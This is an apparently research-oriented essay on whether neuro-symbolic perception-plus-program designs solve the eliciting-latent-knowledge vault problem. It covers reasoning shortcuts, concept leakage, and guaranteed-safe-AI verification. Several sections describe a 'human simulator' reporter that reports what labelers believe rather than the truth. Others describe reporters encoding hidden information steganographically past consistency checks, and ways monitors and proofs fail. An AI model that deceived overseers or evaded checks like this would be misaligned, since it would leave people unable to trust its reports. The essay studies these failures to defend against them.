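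More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the effort of labeling symbols. According to Marconato and colleagues, a 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia ties each symbol to a few labeled examples and classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. If the images for each symbol form separate clusters, this excludes as many shortcuts as labeling every image would. Pretrained vision models can also supply symbol labels, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts. The overview concludes that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require extensive labeling is still an open problem.

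### Why a human simulator needs no symmetry

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to the vault. According to Marconato and colleagues, all theoretical work on reasoning shortcuts assumes that labels follow from the true symbol values. A hidden theft labeled "safe" violates that assumption.

If the training data contain no hidden thefts, the assumption holds. The human simulator then reports the right values for every combination except a missing diamond behind a screen, which never occurs in training. It is still a reasoning shortcut under the overview's definition, which counts a map as a shortcut even if it differs from the correct one only outside the training data. The cause is a gap in the data, as it was with the even and odd digits.

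If we put back the 20 hidden thefts that labelers marked "safe", the human simulator still has the lowest possible loss and still reports false values, so it fits the wording of the 2023 definition. But the counting method cannot find it, because that method relies on the correct map reproducing every label, and here the correct map disagrees with the labels on 20 nights.

The human simulator also survives when the rules have no symmetry. With only "safe" and "stolen" as labels, the vault's program has some symmetry because the labels never depend on "camera blocked". Two combinations of symbol values lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps survive, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Suppose the labelers also record whether a screen is up. Each of the four combinations then has its own label, so only the correct map survives and there are no shortcuts.

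This program looks ideal. By a theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues restate, every module with the lowest possible loss reports the true values in such a case, provided the program cannot become surer of a label by mixing symbol combinations that predict different labels. But on a night with a perfect screen, the labelers write "safe, no screen". The only symbol values that produce this label are "diamond in room: true" and "camera blocked: false", which are both wrong, so the module can fit the label only by reporting what the labelers believe.

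The theorem applies to any values that the sensor record determines and from which the labels follow, whether or not those values are true. Labelers' beliefs after watching the video meet both requirements, because the video is part of the record. If we substitute the believed state for the true state throughout, the theorem guarantees that training produces a human simulator.

Symbol labels are one remedy for shortcuts, but people who watch the same video will mark "diamond in room: true" on the nights with a screen, which reinforces the error. Having the same people label a second task only adds more answers based on the same belief. Reconstruction could in principle help more, because the human simulator gives the same symbol values on a quiet night and on a night with a hidden theft, so the weight reading can't be recovered from them. But the reconstruction method also gives the module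 extra outputs for details such as handwriting style, and these could carry the weight reading while the symbols stay false.

Disagreement between modules can reveal a shortcut, but it would not help here either. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that trains five to ten perception networks and encourages them to find different groundings. In the driving example, one network may report pedestrians as red lights and another may do the reverse, so their average is uncertain about the unreliable symbols. In the vault with four labels, every network that fits the labels gives the same false report on the 20 nights, so their average is wrong but still confident.

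### Rules that the labelers' beliefs would break

The program's symbols can represent labelers' beliefs instead of the truth only if those beliefs are *coherent*, meaning that some assignment of symbol values satisfies the program's rules and yields all the labels. A belief that the diamond is present is usually coherent, because "believed present" obeys the same rules as "present". Someone who believes the diamond is present also believes that the pedestal is occupied, that no thief has left with the diamond and that a buyer could collect it tomorrow.

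Beliefs can fail the test when they change over time. Suppose the program has a rule that the diamond can leave the room only while the door is open, and a switch on the door feeds directly into the program. Take again the thief who comes at eleven and puts up a screen that rips at three:

| Time | Door since the last entry | True state | Labelers' belief at the time | Labelers' belief in hindsight |
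|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm | Closed | Present | Present | Present |
| Midnight | Opened at 11 pm | Gone | Present | Gone |
| 4 am | Closed | Gone | Gone | Gone |

The labelers' beliefs at the time break the rule. They believed the diamond was there at midnight and gone by four, although the door stayed shut. Each belief was the best available at that hour, but together they describe an impossible sequence of events.

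Whether this exposes the human simulator depends on how heavily training weights the rule. Suppose the training loss includes a penalty for improbable sequences of symbol values, and the program treats a disappearance through a closed door as 10,000 times less likely than one through an open door. Reporting the labelers' momentary beliefs then adds ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats more to the loss than reporting the truth. But each "safe" label that someone writes while the screen is up adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats more to the truthful module's loss than to the human simulator's. With one such label, the truthful module has the lower loss. With two, the losses are nearly equal, and with three the human simulator's is lower. Labeling the video every hour would therefore favor the human simulator, because the labelers would repeat the same mistake while the penalty for the disappearance through the closed door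 applies only once.

The rule has no effect if the screen never rips, because the labelers then believe "present" all night, which is a possible sequence of events. It also cannot catch a module that outputs what labelers will believe in hindsight, although on this night that belief is true.

Rules that connect different sensors have a similar weakness. The program could include the rule that the scale shows a normal weight whenever the diamond is in the room. If the perception module supplies the symbol "weight normal", it can set that to true along with "diamond in room", since anyone who thinks the diamond is there expects a normal weight. If the program instead reads the scale directly, wrongly setting "diamond in room" to true contradicts the reading.

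### Any interpretation that makes the teacher right

More generally, when a reporter learns from answers, a label tests only whether the symbol values lead the program to what the labeler wrote. The reporter can therefore learn any interpretation of the symbols that makes the labeler's answers true.

A foreign-language teacher might mistake a wax apple for a real one and call it by the word for "apple". A learner who assumes the teacher never makes mistakes has to conclude that the word means something like "looks like an apple". With every mistake of this kind, that wrong meaning fits the teacher's usage better than the correct one does. In the vault, the labelers are wrong on 20 of the 1,000 nights if their label means "there is a diamond on the pedestal", but right on all of them if it means "the video would convince a person that there is".

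Adding more symbols and more rules relating them might rule out every interpretation except the true one. A single word has many possible meanings, but a large set of words that people use together has far fewer possible interpretations. The digit experiments showed the same effect when products were added to the sums.

Adding rules to the program excludes arbitrary interpretations of its symbols. A module that labels pedestrians as red lights will fail once the program includes a rule that treats the two differently and the data contain cases where the rule applies. But labelers' false beliefs are connected to one another. When a screen fools labelers, they picture a complete vault with a diamond in it, and the programmers' rules are also true of that imagined vault. The improved human simulator of Christiano and colleagues is especially hard to exclude this way because it derives all its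 answers from one model of the world in human concepts. At any given moment, its answers are consistent with each other even where a real labeler's would not be.

The argument is weaker in practice because real labelers contradict each other and themselves. No interpretation then makes all their answers true, and the truthful one may come closest. The labelers' picture of the vault may also leave out some rules. For example, they may not think to compare the time of a disappearance with the door's record, or they may have no access to the scale. Such a rule can be evidence against their beliefs, provided that the module doesn't supply both sides of the comparison.

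## How symbols can carry information they are not supposed to carry

If the program also has to predict sensor readings, true symbol values should be more useful to it than the labelers' beliefs. This requires a *bottleneck*, meaning the program gets all its information about the world from the symbols.

### A predictor that depends on the reporter's answers

In 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar turned this hope into a training method, and the Alignment Research Center awarded it a prize. It is the design mentioned earlier that forces the predictor to rely on the reporter's answers. It works in five steps:

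1. The reporter processes the first part of a video, after which it can answer questions about the scene in ordinary language.
2. The predictor does not receive the video. It sends questions to the reporter and receives answers.
3. From these answers, the predictor forecasts the rest of the video.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the forecast error. The predictor learns which questions to ask by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.
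5. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its language close to theirs.

Suppose a thief hangs a screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips in the second half of the video. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the predictor can forecast an empty pedestal. If the reporter gives the answer labelers would believe, the predictor forecasts a diamond and its error rises. The training videos have to include such cases.

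In the vault's two-part system, the symbolic program takes the predictor's place.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe a way around the bottleneck. The predictor could query the reporter for the raw sensor readings and infer the theft from them. Its forecasts would then be good even if the reporter answered every question about the diamond like a human simulator. A short, fixed list of symbols prevents this, unless the list includes the raw readings.

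### Answers as a code

The other weakness they list is harder to remove. Joint training rewards any answer that improves the forecast, whether or not it is true. The reporter's answers can therefore become a code that the predictor learns to read, and the code need not match the ordinary meaning of the words. Hiding information in an innocent-looking message is called *steganography*.

The Alignment Research Center gives two simple examples. A reporter could encode other information in the wording of an answer without changing the answer's meaning. Or it could answer arbitrarily when people don't know the truth, and use those answers to carry other information.

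A symbol has more room for a code when the true answers are more predictable. Suppose the vault's 1,000 nights include 100 thefts in plain view and the 20 hidden ones. The diamond is then missing on 12% of nights, and a truthful "diamond in room" carries an average of 0.53 bits of information per night. A yes-or-no symbol can carry up to 1 bit, so a code that used "true" and "false" equally often could carry almost twice as much information as truthful answers. The driving program's 21 symbols have about two million possible combinations of values.

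One fix is to allow only a small set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that wording cannot carry hidden information. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar also suggest penalizing long answers, answers with high entropy, and questions or answers that don't resemble human ones. An entropy penalty discourages elaborate codes, but it can also favor the human simulator over a truthful reporter. In the vault example, the human simulator reports the diamond missing on only 10% of nights because it leaves out the hidden thefts. Its answers have an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for truthful answers.

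Consistency checks are a further fix. If the reporter has to give answers that fit together, it can't make up each uncertain answer independently.

The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could still encode information in its choice of a complete, consistent story. Many different worlds would produce the same video. Some of the differences between them, like events on the far side of the moon, are irrelevant to the task, and developers can avoid asking about those. But the video also does not establish whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is what the vault's owner most wants to know.

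If a night's video shows nothing unusual, both "no screen, diamond present" and "perfect screen, diamond gone" fit it. A reporter could give the second answer whenever the lights are about to flicker and still pass the consistency checks, and a predictor trained with that reporter could learn to forecast a flicker from the answer.

Such a code may be too hard to compute in practice. The Alignment Research Center calls its objection a substantial extra pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that were vulnerable only to this objection.

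### How much room a fixed program leaves

A program that people wrote in advance cannot learn a new meaning for a symbol. If the module sets "camera blocked" to true to signal that the lights are about to flicker, the vault's program still calls a guard. An incorrect value therefore lowers the training loss only if the program's existing rules produce a better prediction from it than from the correct value.

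*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the reasoning shortcuts in a task where a system decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. With a small range of digits and the correct rule built in, there are 64. If the system also has to learn the rule, about 100,000 wrong combinations of symbols and rules fit the labels.

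In one such combination, the module reports only whether each digit is odd, and the learned rule subtracts the second value from the first. This gives the right label for two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1, which is not a valid label. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models without any even-odd pairs and then tested them on those pairs. A model trained without labels for the symbols or the rule had an F1 score of 1 out of 100. Correct symbol labels raised the score to 40, and labels for both raised it to 97.

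Still, on the full version of the odd-or-even task, a system given the right rule scored 99 on the labels but only 43 on the digits. A similar system that had to learn the rule also scored 99 on the labels, but only 7 on the digits. In a task with pictures of colored objects, the system with built-in rules scored 25 on the symbols, barely better than the 22 scored by the system that had to learn them.

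A fixed program can also pass on unintended information through the probabilities it receives. If q is the probability that the module gives to "diamond in room", the vault's program predicts "safe" with probability 0.01 + 0.98q, so the module can produce any prediction from 0.01 to 0.99 by varying q. The 76% probability of theft in the morning-labels case was a code of this kind.

If the program is missing a rule, training can even reward the module for reporting something that is neither true nor what labelers believe. Suppose the program also has to predict the weight on the pedestal every hour, and its only rule for this is that the weight is normal if the diamond is there and zero otherwise. A thief takes the diamond in plain view and leaves a stone of the same weight. The module must now report that the diamond is gone for the program to predict the label "stolen", but that it is present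 for the program to predict the weight. Because there are many weight readings and only one label, the module gets the lowest loss by reporting a diamond that nobody believes is there.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have measured unintended information mostly in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a label through named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network takes an X-ray and outputs concepts such as "bone spurs", and a second component, the *head*, predicts the severity of arthritis from them. The head corresponds to the symbolic program, but it usually learns its rules from data. *Leakage* is information that the concept values carry beyond the concepts' intended meaning.

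These models usually train on labels for the concepts as well as the outcome. There are three ways to do it:

- In *independent* training, the network learns from the concept labels alone, and the head learns from the true concept values.
- In *sequential* training, the network learns in the same way, but the head then learns from the network's outputs.
- In *joint* training, both learn together and minimize the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

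λ sets the weight of the concept labels in training. A perception module trained only through the program's predictions is like a joint model with λ = 0, except that the module's head is fixed.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by making the bottleneck as narrow as possible. They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, and trained models that had only one of the concepts to work with. If no information leaked, such a model should predict arthritis about as well as the true value of that concept does. The table gives the prediction error:

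| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did nearly as well with one concept as with ten. So a single number named after one feature of the knee evidently encoded much of what the network had learned about arthritis.

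Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information can leak even when the network and the head that uses its outputs are trained separately, one after the other. They trained a network to recognise the digits 4 and 5 on images that contained neither, so the correct label for both was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a head trained on the network's outputs could tell odd from even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

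The outputs were probabilities, which vary even when the answer is always "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the probability of "4" gives some information about which digit is in the image. Training did not reward the network for conveying this information, but the head still learned to use it.

This explains most of the difference between separate training methods. A sequential head can learn to use any information in the network's outputs, whereas an independent head learns from true values, so it can't. A human-written program is more like the independent head, which is an advantage of the two-part design.

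Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, but the model had outputs for only two. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare output for the third concept did not reliably help, because the missing information didn't consistently end up there.

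### Why accuracy does not reveal leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". Leakage of this kind doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so it is difficult to notice with the usual measures.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two jointly trained models, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both models got every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced the concept values with the true ones, the λ = 0.1 model's head did as well as a head trained on true values, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The λ = 0.01 model's concept outputs had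 always fallen on the correct side of 50%, but its head had relied on their exact values.

They define two scores that detect this directly. Both use *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. *Concepts-task leakage* compares what the reported value ĉ of a concept reveals about the label *y* with what the true value *c* reveals:

CTL = max(0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y))

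Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Interconcept leakage* is the corresponding score for pairs of concepts, and measures how much more information they carry about each other than their true values do. On all eight datasets, the first score correlated with the damage from inserting true values, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

The human simulator in the vault would also have a positive concepts-task leakage score. With 100 thefts in plain view and 20 hidden ones, its "diamond in room" symbol determines the label completely, while the true state removes only 83% of the uncertainty about the label. Its score is therefore 0.17, and the truthful module's is zero. But calculating these scores requires knowing the true state on every night. If the labelers also supply the "true" values, the human simulator scores zero as well.

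Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage at first, but never to zero. Above about 10, the models often learned the task badly or leaked more again. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a head too simple to express the true rule increased it in 7 of 9, and putting more weight on the concept labels usually couldn't offset this increase. The result for simple heads suggests that an oversimplified program would also cause extra information to leak into the symbols, as in the case of the stone, although the heads in these experiments were not fixed.

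Later comparisons show how much the design matters. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs, using a single training run for each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic version | 0.108 | 0.041 |
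| ECBM, an energy-based version | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last design scores well only because it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry any information. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the predictions go through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats bypassing the concepts as another form of leakage and notes that preventing it can substantially reduce accuracy.

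Leakage is hard to measure. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

### Hard values and other remedies

The leaks in the digit and shape experiments depended on *soft* values, which can lie anywhere between true and false. Parisini and colleagues point out that leakage is zero by construction when a model uses *hard* values, which are exactly true or false, and trains its two parts independently.

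Many hard values together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless yes-or-no concepts by randomly splitting the space of possible images in two, and used them to predict whether a digit was even. Accuracy was 56% with one hard concept and 78% with 100. With soft values, it was 59% and 92%. The hard values may not count as leakage, because each can be correct for its own concept, but they show that a long list of symbols can carry information about an image that nobody intended it to carry.

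In the vault, rounding would fix the case of the morning labels. A 76% probability of theft would become "diamond in room: false" on all 20 nights, which is correct. Rounding would not help with the ordinary human simulator, whose values on those nights are already close to true or false, but wrong.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a remedy that keeps soft values. They argue that ordinary training only requires each output to contain its concept, and an output that encoded the entire image would meet that requirement. So they add a penalty on everything else the output contains:

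I(z_j; x | c_j)

This is the information that output z_j carries about the sensor record *x* once the value of its concept c_j is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty in effect pulls the output toward one fixed number when the concept is true and toward another when it is false.

This penalty also depends on who supplies c_j. If labelers mark "diamond in room: true" on the 20 nights with a hidden theft, the penalty pulls the module's output on those nights toward the number it gives on a quiet night. If the module had been giving slightly lower values on those 20 nights because of the weight reading, that difference would count as leakage under their labels, and the penalty would remove the only sign of the theft in the symbol.

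Independent training has the same problem. When people have already written the program, independent training means training the module on symbol labels alone. This removes the module's incentive to encode extra information, but also its incentive to help the program predict what happens when the screen comes down. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar were counting on the second incentive to make the reporter truthful.

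## What the two-part design changes and what it leaves unsolved

The main attraction of the two-part design is that people choose the concepts first, so nobody has to work out how a predictor whose concepts people didn't choose represents the diamond. The obvious objection is that this only moves the translation problem, because a learned function still has to turn pixels and weight readings into "diamond in room", and people can't read that function any better than the predictor. We call this objection the *conservation claim*.

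The claim is right for questions about the present. If we remove the part of the original vault's predictor and reporter that outputs the predicted video, the remaining network takes in sensor data and answers whether the diamond is there, which is a perception module's job. The last layer of any perception module also acts as a reporter on the layers before it. If the same people label the same nights, training rewards both designs for the same answers, and a human simulator does equally well in either.

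Any advantage must therefore come from what surrounds this function, mainly the readable program and the short list of symbols.

### What a symbol's name contributes

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that logical and probabilistic models only look easier to understand than neural networks. His example is a small Bayes net of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The calculations don't use these words, so replacing every name with a random string would leave the predictions unchanged. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

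Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. So the fair test is to delete the variables' names and try to work out what each one tracks. People can't do this any better for a node called "tree" than for a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He suggests we may be lucky that the variables in neural networks come without names, because people who see a name can wrongly think they know what the variable means.

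In the vault example, renaming "diamond in room" to "symbol 1" would not change training. The program would predict "safe" whenever symbol 1 is true, and the human simulator would have the same loss as before.

One reply in the discussion of Wentworth's essay is that engineering grounds the symbols, since "season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. This is correct for some symbols, such as the state of the vault's door, where a switch can feed straight into the program and an electrician can inspect the wiring. But nobody can wire up "diamond in room" that way, so the vault needs a neural network. Wentworth adds that variables in hand-written programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

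Other commenters, one of them a researcher in probabilistic programming, reply that being able to follow a model's structure helps even if its names are uninformative. The Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz are very large examples that support their view. These may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but they are far easier to understand than a trained network.

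The answers to this reply concern scale. People wrote those programs piece by piece, but a program that learns a model of the whole world from data might need billions of elements that nobody has named. A later review of Wentworth's essay compares the number of unlabeled parameters that a probabilistic program and a neural network need for the same task. A program with 5 is obviously more interpretable than a network with 5,000, but people would understand neither a program with a trillion nor a network with a quadrillion, even though the ratio is the same.

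A more basic problem with using game engines as evidence is that a game engine doesn't have to perceive anything. A designer places a diamond in a scene and the engine computes how light and gravity act on it, so there is no question of whether the diamond is really there. Game engines show that a large symbolic program can stay readable, but they are no evidence about the network that would have to infer the scene from camera images.

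### Making the translation itself readable

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, proposes to address the translation problem directly with an automatic process that outputs a complete world model as a symbolic program, including the steps that lead from raw data to high-level concepts. Reading the program would be hard, like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, but people know how to do both.

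The proposed mechanism is compression. When a diamond moves across a video, thousands of pixels change together. A compressor saves space by storing the diamond's position once and deriving the pixels from it. Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a large, varied dataset to consist of such variables at every level, much as a biologist describes a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells.

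The process measures length in a language that people know, such as Python, to keep the result readable. It may introduce concepts that are new to people, but it has to define them in that language, and every definition adds to the total length. Defining a concept with a neural network would add a lot of length because the definition would have to list every parameter. The shortest definitions should therefore be chains of simple steps that a person can follow.

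If this worked, "diamond in room" would have a definition traceable to pixels and weight readings, and an auditor could check whether it tracks the diamond or a labeler's opinion. So far it is only a plan, though Ruthenis describes the theory of learning an abstraction from many examples as well developed. The problem of recognising a known object in different data, such as the diamond after the camera moves, has not yet been formally stated, and the vault needs this part most. Almost no work has been done on sorting raw data into suitable training examples. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project is three to five years.

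A commenter from program induction, the automatic construction of programs from data, objects that the proposal would require a revolution in that field, which has used neural methods and layered representations for years. Ruthenis replies that new theory can make a hard problem easy, as the car made it easy to move faster than a horse. This reply gives a reason not to dismiss the idea but doesn't provide a method, and Ruthenis prefers not to publish the details.

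Another objection rests on Shane Legg's 2006 theorem, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answers that complex things can still be navigable. Wikipedia is too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet readers can look up and understand a single article. This seems right, because the theorem limits how short a model can be, not how well organized it is.

Ruthenis's main evidence that such a model can exist is that people can interpret their own world models symbolically. A critic replies that they mostly can't, and this is the most important objection for perception. People ride bicycles without being able to say how, and painting would be much easier to learn if they could inspect their own vision symbolically. Ruthenis allows in a footnote that people may be able to access some parts of their world models only by intuition, and would accept an artificial model that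 is as understandable as a person's own. That would not be enough for the vault, because people recognise a diamond on video without knowing the rules they follow.

### Whether human concepts make a human simulator

A more radical version of the conservation claim is that the two-part system would be a human simulator by design, however carefully engineers trained it. The improved human simulator reasons in human concepts, but better than any person. A symbolic program also consists of human concepts, so running inference in it would be exactly what the improved human simulator does. Anything that people don't already understand could enter only through the perception module.

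The vault can test this. Of its 1,000 nights, 880 are quiet, 100 have a theft in plain view and 20 have a theft behind a perfect screen. Suppose the program has rules for how each of these affects the video and the scale, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the readings to the state:

P(diamond gone | video shows a diamond) = 20 / (880 + 20) ≈ 2%

P(diamond gone | video shows a diamond, weight is zero) = 20 / 20 = 100%

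The program infers from the video alone that the diamond is almost certainly there and misses all 20 hidden thefts, but it catches every one when it also has the scale. Adding the scale changes its evidence and not its concepts, so the radical version is wrong about thefts that people would recognise if they saw the whole sensor record.

It does better with attacks that human concepts don't cover, such as the one that exploits an unknown property of transistors. Suppose the video and the weight both look normal on another 1,000 nights, but on 10 of them the thief has used the transistor attack to steal the diamond. A faint electrical pattern that nobody understands appears on 9 of these 10 nights and on 9 of the other 990. The program has no rule about the pattern, so it puts the chance of theft at 1% every night. A network that has learned the association puts it at 9/18, or 50%, when the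 pattern appears and at about 0.1% when it doesn't.

A perception module can use such a network, because its symbols must be human concepts but the evidence for them need not be. The program could then react to an attack that its authors never imagined. The radical version is right that this knowledge comes in through perception, so the original difficulty remains in full. The module must act as a direct translator, and reading the program's rules can't show whether it does. The module would also need an inspector's labels to learn the association, because the video looks normal on all 1,000 nights.

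New knowledge about how the world changes can't enter the program this way. Suppose the pattern also meant that the door's lock would fail within the hour. The program has no symbol or rule for this, so the module could influence the forecast only by falsely reporting some other symbol.

### The two designs side by side

Comparing the designs on the vault shows that the two-part system loses something as well:

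| In the vault | Single network with a reporter | Perception module and program |
|---|---|---|
| What the learned translation covers | Any question people might ask | Two symbols |
| How it predicts what happens next | In concepts of the network's own | With rules that people wrote |
| A wrong prediction because of a back door that nobody considered | No line of code to correct | Someone can find the missing rule and add it |
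| Theft behind a perfect screen, labels from the video | The predictor may represent the theft, but the reporter may still answer "present" | The module may output "true" and may never have learned to detect the theft |
| Transistor attack | The predictor may represent it, and the reporter would have to translate it | Only the module can detect it |
| Perfect screen, and a stone of the diamond's weight on the scale | No trace to detect | No trace to detect |
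| A new question, such as whether the diamond is scratched | People can ask at once, but the answer may be wrong | Programmers must add a symbol and train the module again |

The readable program is the clearest gain. When a single network wrongly forecasts that the diamond will be safe tomorrow, nobody can easily tell whether the error was in its perception of the current state or in its prediction of what would follow. With the two-part system, someone can enter the correct symbols by hand and rerun the program, and if the forecast is then right, the fault was in perception.

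A short list of symbols also makes testing manageable. Two yes-or-no symbols have four combinations, and engineers can stage all of them. If they stage 300 thefts behind screens and the module reports every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such thefts, because a module that missed 1% would report all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This result applies only to the kinds of screen they staged and the module they tested, since further training together with the program could change what the symbols track.

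The two-part design does worse in the row about perfect screens, because a module trained only on labels gets no reward for representing hidden thefts. Pretraining the module on sensor data adds that reward, but it also gives the module its own predictor. The two designs then differ mainly in the program that follows the module.

### What a proof about the program guarantees

People can do more with a readable program than inspect it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

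The vault's program is so small that a verifier could prove things about it by checking four cases. One provable property is that the program calls a guard whenever "camera blocked" is true. The proof leaves only one way for a screen to go unanswered:

P(no guard | screen) = P(module misses the screen | screen)

If the module is a human simulator, this probability is 100% for perfect screens, and the proof is still valid. Average accuracy would not reveal the problem either. The symbol is correct on 980 of the 1,000 nights, but all 20 errors fall on nights when the owner needs the guard.

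Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of this gap. They rank safety specifications from level 0 to level 7. Level 4 closely resembles the two-part design, with top-level rules written in logic and uninterpreted neural networks connecting some human concepts to physical states. They note in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because predictions depend on initial conditions, which people must infer from observations.

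Another footnote gives a simple bound for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a property that someone has proved in the model should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Let δ be the probability that the symbols are already wrong at the start. The bound becomes

P(property holds) ≥ (1 − δ) · (1 − ε)^n

With hourly steps over 30 days, *n* is 720. If the starting symbols are correct, an ε of 0.01% guarantees the property with 93% probability, but an ε of 0.1% guarantees it with only 49% probability.

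In an adversarial setting, δ is an even bigger problem than ε because it isn't a fixed rate. A thief who understands the module can choose a screen that makes δ nearly 1. A planner that searches for actions whose prediction is "safe" can do the same, as in the original vault. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this danger for vague concepts like "harm", where a stand-in can agree with human judgment in normal situations but stop agreeing once a system optimizes for it.

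The proposed defense against tampering is to build sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any interference. For example, a device could erase its private keys if someone tampered with it, so it could no longer sign its recordings. This would stop a thief who replaces the camera or alters its memory, but not one who hangs a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, because the camera would still work correctly and sign a genuine recording of the screen.

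### Critics of guaranteed safety

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but no proof covered the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

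Dickson also thinks Dalrymple and colleagues underestimate the problem of initial conditions, which he says is often the hardest and most expensive part of modeling a real system. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a more ambitious plan than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These are reasonable goals, but the inputs, a DNA order or a password, are already strings of symbols, so neither system needs a neural network to identify what is in front of a camera.

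*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, who helped write the proposal, defends the approach on more general grounds. A model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature or having complete data about the starting conditions. A *runtime monitor* can then compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a more cautious backup system when they disagree.

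A sound model of the vault would have to treat a video of a diamond as consistent with two states: the diamond is there, or it is gone and there is a screen. Nobody could then prove from the video that the diamond is safe. If a guard checked the vault on every such night, he would make 900 trips to discover 20 thefts. Reading the scale directly would reduce this to 20 trips, on the nights when the weight is zero, but only if the model includes the assumption that thieves never leave a stone of the right weight. Without this assumption, the guard would still have to make 900 trips. How useful the guarantee is depends on what people are willing to assume about ways of fooling the sensors.

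The perception module can also remove the model's uncertainty before the program runs. If it outputs "diamond in room: true" with near certainty, it has already discarded the possibility of a screen, so the program can't account for it. A runtime monitor has the same weakness unless it compares the program's predictions with the raw readings instead of later symbols from the same module.

In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The same critic likes runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That second claim is too strong, because a proof holds only relative to a model and monitoring checks that model, so an engineer can want both. Still, a system that needs the check has no unconditional guarantee about the world.

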